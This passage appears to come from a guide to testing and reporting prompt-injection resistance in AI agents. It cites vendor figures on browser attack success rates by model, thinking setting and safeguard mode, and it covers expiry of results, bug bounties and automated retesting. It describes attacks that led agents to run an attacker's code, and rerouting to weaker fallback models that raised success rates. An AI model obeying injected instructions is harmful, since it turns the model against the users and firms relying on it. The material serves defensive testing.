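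Journalists can overstate a vendor's results. After Anthropic reported no successful browser attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, a headline in The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that the model "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection. Anthropic's result held only in one product with its strongest safeguards on. In September, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a researcher had tricked another Anthropic product into running an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic responded that the product was working as designed, so it also helps if the tester and the client agree in advance on what counts as a failure.

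A clean report also needs a list of what the tester examined. Pulse Security notes that a report listing only failures is insufficient under the OWASP Application Security Verification Standard, a widely used checklist for web applications. OSSTMM calls for a section on which parts of the test the tester completed, which they did not, and why. For an agent, a table with the number of scenarios and attempts at each of the six places would be enough. The reader could then see if one place got only two scenarios.

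If some scenarios break, the estimate needs the same care. Three broken scenarios in a random sample of 40 is 7.5%, but the two-sided 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 20%. "Three of the 40 scenarios broke" is a better headline than "7.5% vulnerable".

### When the result expires

A test covers one configuration on one day. Anthropic's browser tests show how much results can vary. The company tests its models in Claude Cowork, a product that can operate a browser, with ten attempts per scenario. It reports results without safeguards and with "auto mode", which uses classifiers to check incoming text and another classifier to block dangerous actions. The figures come from the cards Anthropic published in July and September.

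| Model and date of card | Thinking | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, July | On | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8, July | Off | 17.8% | 60 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5, July | On | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, July | Off | 4.30% | 15 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, September | On | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
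| Sonnet 5, September | On | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Fable 5, September | On | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 1 of 110 |
| Fable 5.1, September | On | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

If a firm had tested its agent on Opus 4.8 and then upgraded to Opus 5, its report would have overstated the attack success rate by a factor of more than eight. A report can also understate the rate after a model change. On the September scenarios, moving from Opus 5 to Fable 5, which Anthropic considered at least as capable overall, would have nearly tripled the rate. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the four models.

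One setting can matter almost as much. Turning thinking on raised the rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5%. For Opus 5, the two July figures differ by only about eight successes in 1,290 attempts, which could easily be chance. It is also somewhat unclear what the "off" rows measured, because Anthropic reported in September that users can't turn thinking off in Claude Cowork.

Safeguards had the largest effect. Auto mode reduced the attempt success rate against Opus 4.8 with thinking on from 31.5% to 0.08%, a single success. A report on an agent with auto mode on therefore no longer applies once someone turns that mode off. Claude Cowork still scans incoming text with auto mode off, so the rate without safeguards would probably be too high, but the two cards give no browser figure for that setting.

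Anthropic selected the 129 scenarios to make sure that the model always saw the attack, so they are not a random sample. If they were, a result of 0 of 129 would put an upper bound of 2.3% on the share that would break within ten attempts. For the September test, attackers developed their texts against the older Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused those texts on later models. A zero with auto mode on is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who practises against auto mode.

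The configuration can also change mid-session without any action by the client. In the September test, classifiers for hacking-related content rerouted 11% of the Fable 5.1 attempts to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in about 17% of the rerouted attempts (20 of the 29 total successes), compared with under 1% of the attempts that Fable 5.1 completed itself. A tester should record which model answered each request and note in the report that changing the fallback model changes the agent.

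Vendors also update safeguards separately from models. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that new safeguards for its browser extension had cut an adaptive attacker's success rate against the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, from 10.7% to 2.0%. A later update might not help, and the model's name would stay the same.

Finally, a result can go out of date even if the agent doesn't change, because stronger attacks can be developed. In the September test, Gray Swan's original coding attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5, while the stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios.

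So the report should list the changes that end its validity: a new model or fallback, a changed thinking setting, a safeguard update, new standing instructions, a new tool or account, or a new place where strangers can write. It should also have an expiry date, because attacks improve. No study has established the right interval, but three months seems long enough, given how quickly models are replaced. Opus 5 came out on 24 July, and its successor, Opus 5.5, came out 60 days later. By 9 November, Anthropic had replaced the September models too (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

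A new model doesn't change what the agent's account can open, so the tester needs to repeat permission checks only when somebody changes the machine, the accounts or the network rules.

### What other kinds of testing add

A longer test allows more attempts at each scenario. Eight copies running day and night for five days could make 19,200 attempts, or 80 at each of the 240 scenarios. If all of them failed, the upper bound for each scenario would be 3.7%, compared with 26% after ten failed attempts. More time also helps with attacks that need many attempts. Against some defences, Nasr and colleagues' search needed a median of 110 attempts for its first success, which a limit of ten would almost always miss. The extra days are probably best used for a second tester, though, because the ten professionals who tested the university network mostly found different flaws.

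A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they report, adds variety to the attacks. Anthropic finds that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at discovering creative attacks, and a bounty can attract hundreds of researchers. But the company usually can't tell how many people tried and failed, so a month without reports could mean that the agent is strong or that nobody was interested. Bounties are also slow to start. Earlier Anthropic cards included results from a live bounty, but the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when Anthropic released the model. A firm with an internal agent may not be able to run a bounty, because outsiders would need access to the agent.

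Unlike either of these, automated retesting can catch a change on the day it happens. The scenarios, scripts and successful texts from a short assessment are most of what the firm needs to start. With eight copies running at once, 59 attempts take 24 minutes. If an update has raised the average success rate to 5%, those attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. For a text that used to work one time in five, 14 attempts without a success give the same confidence that a repair has stopped it.

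Retesting becomes less reliable as the attack texts get old. Anthropic warns in both cards that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security. A firm could reasonably run the automated set after every update, bring back a human tester every few months to try new attacks, and add the successful ones to the set.
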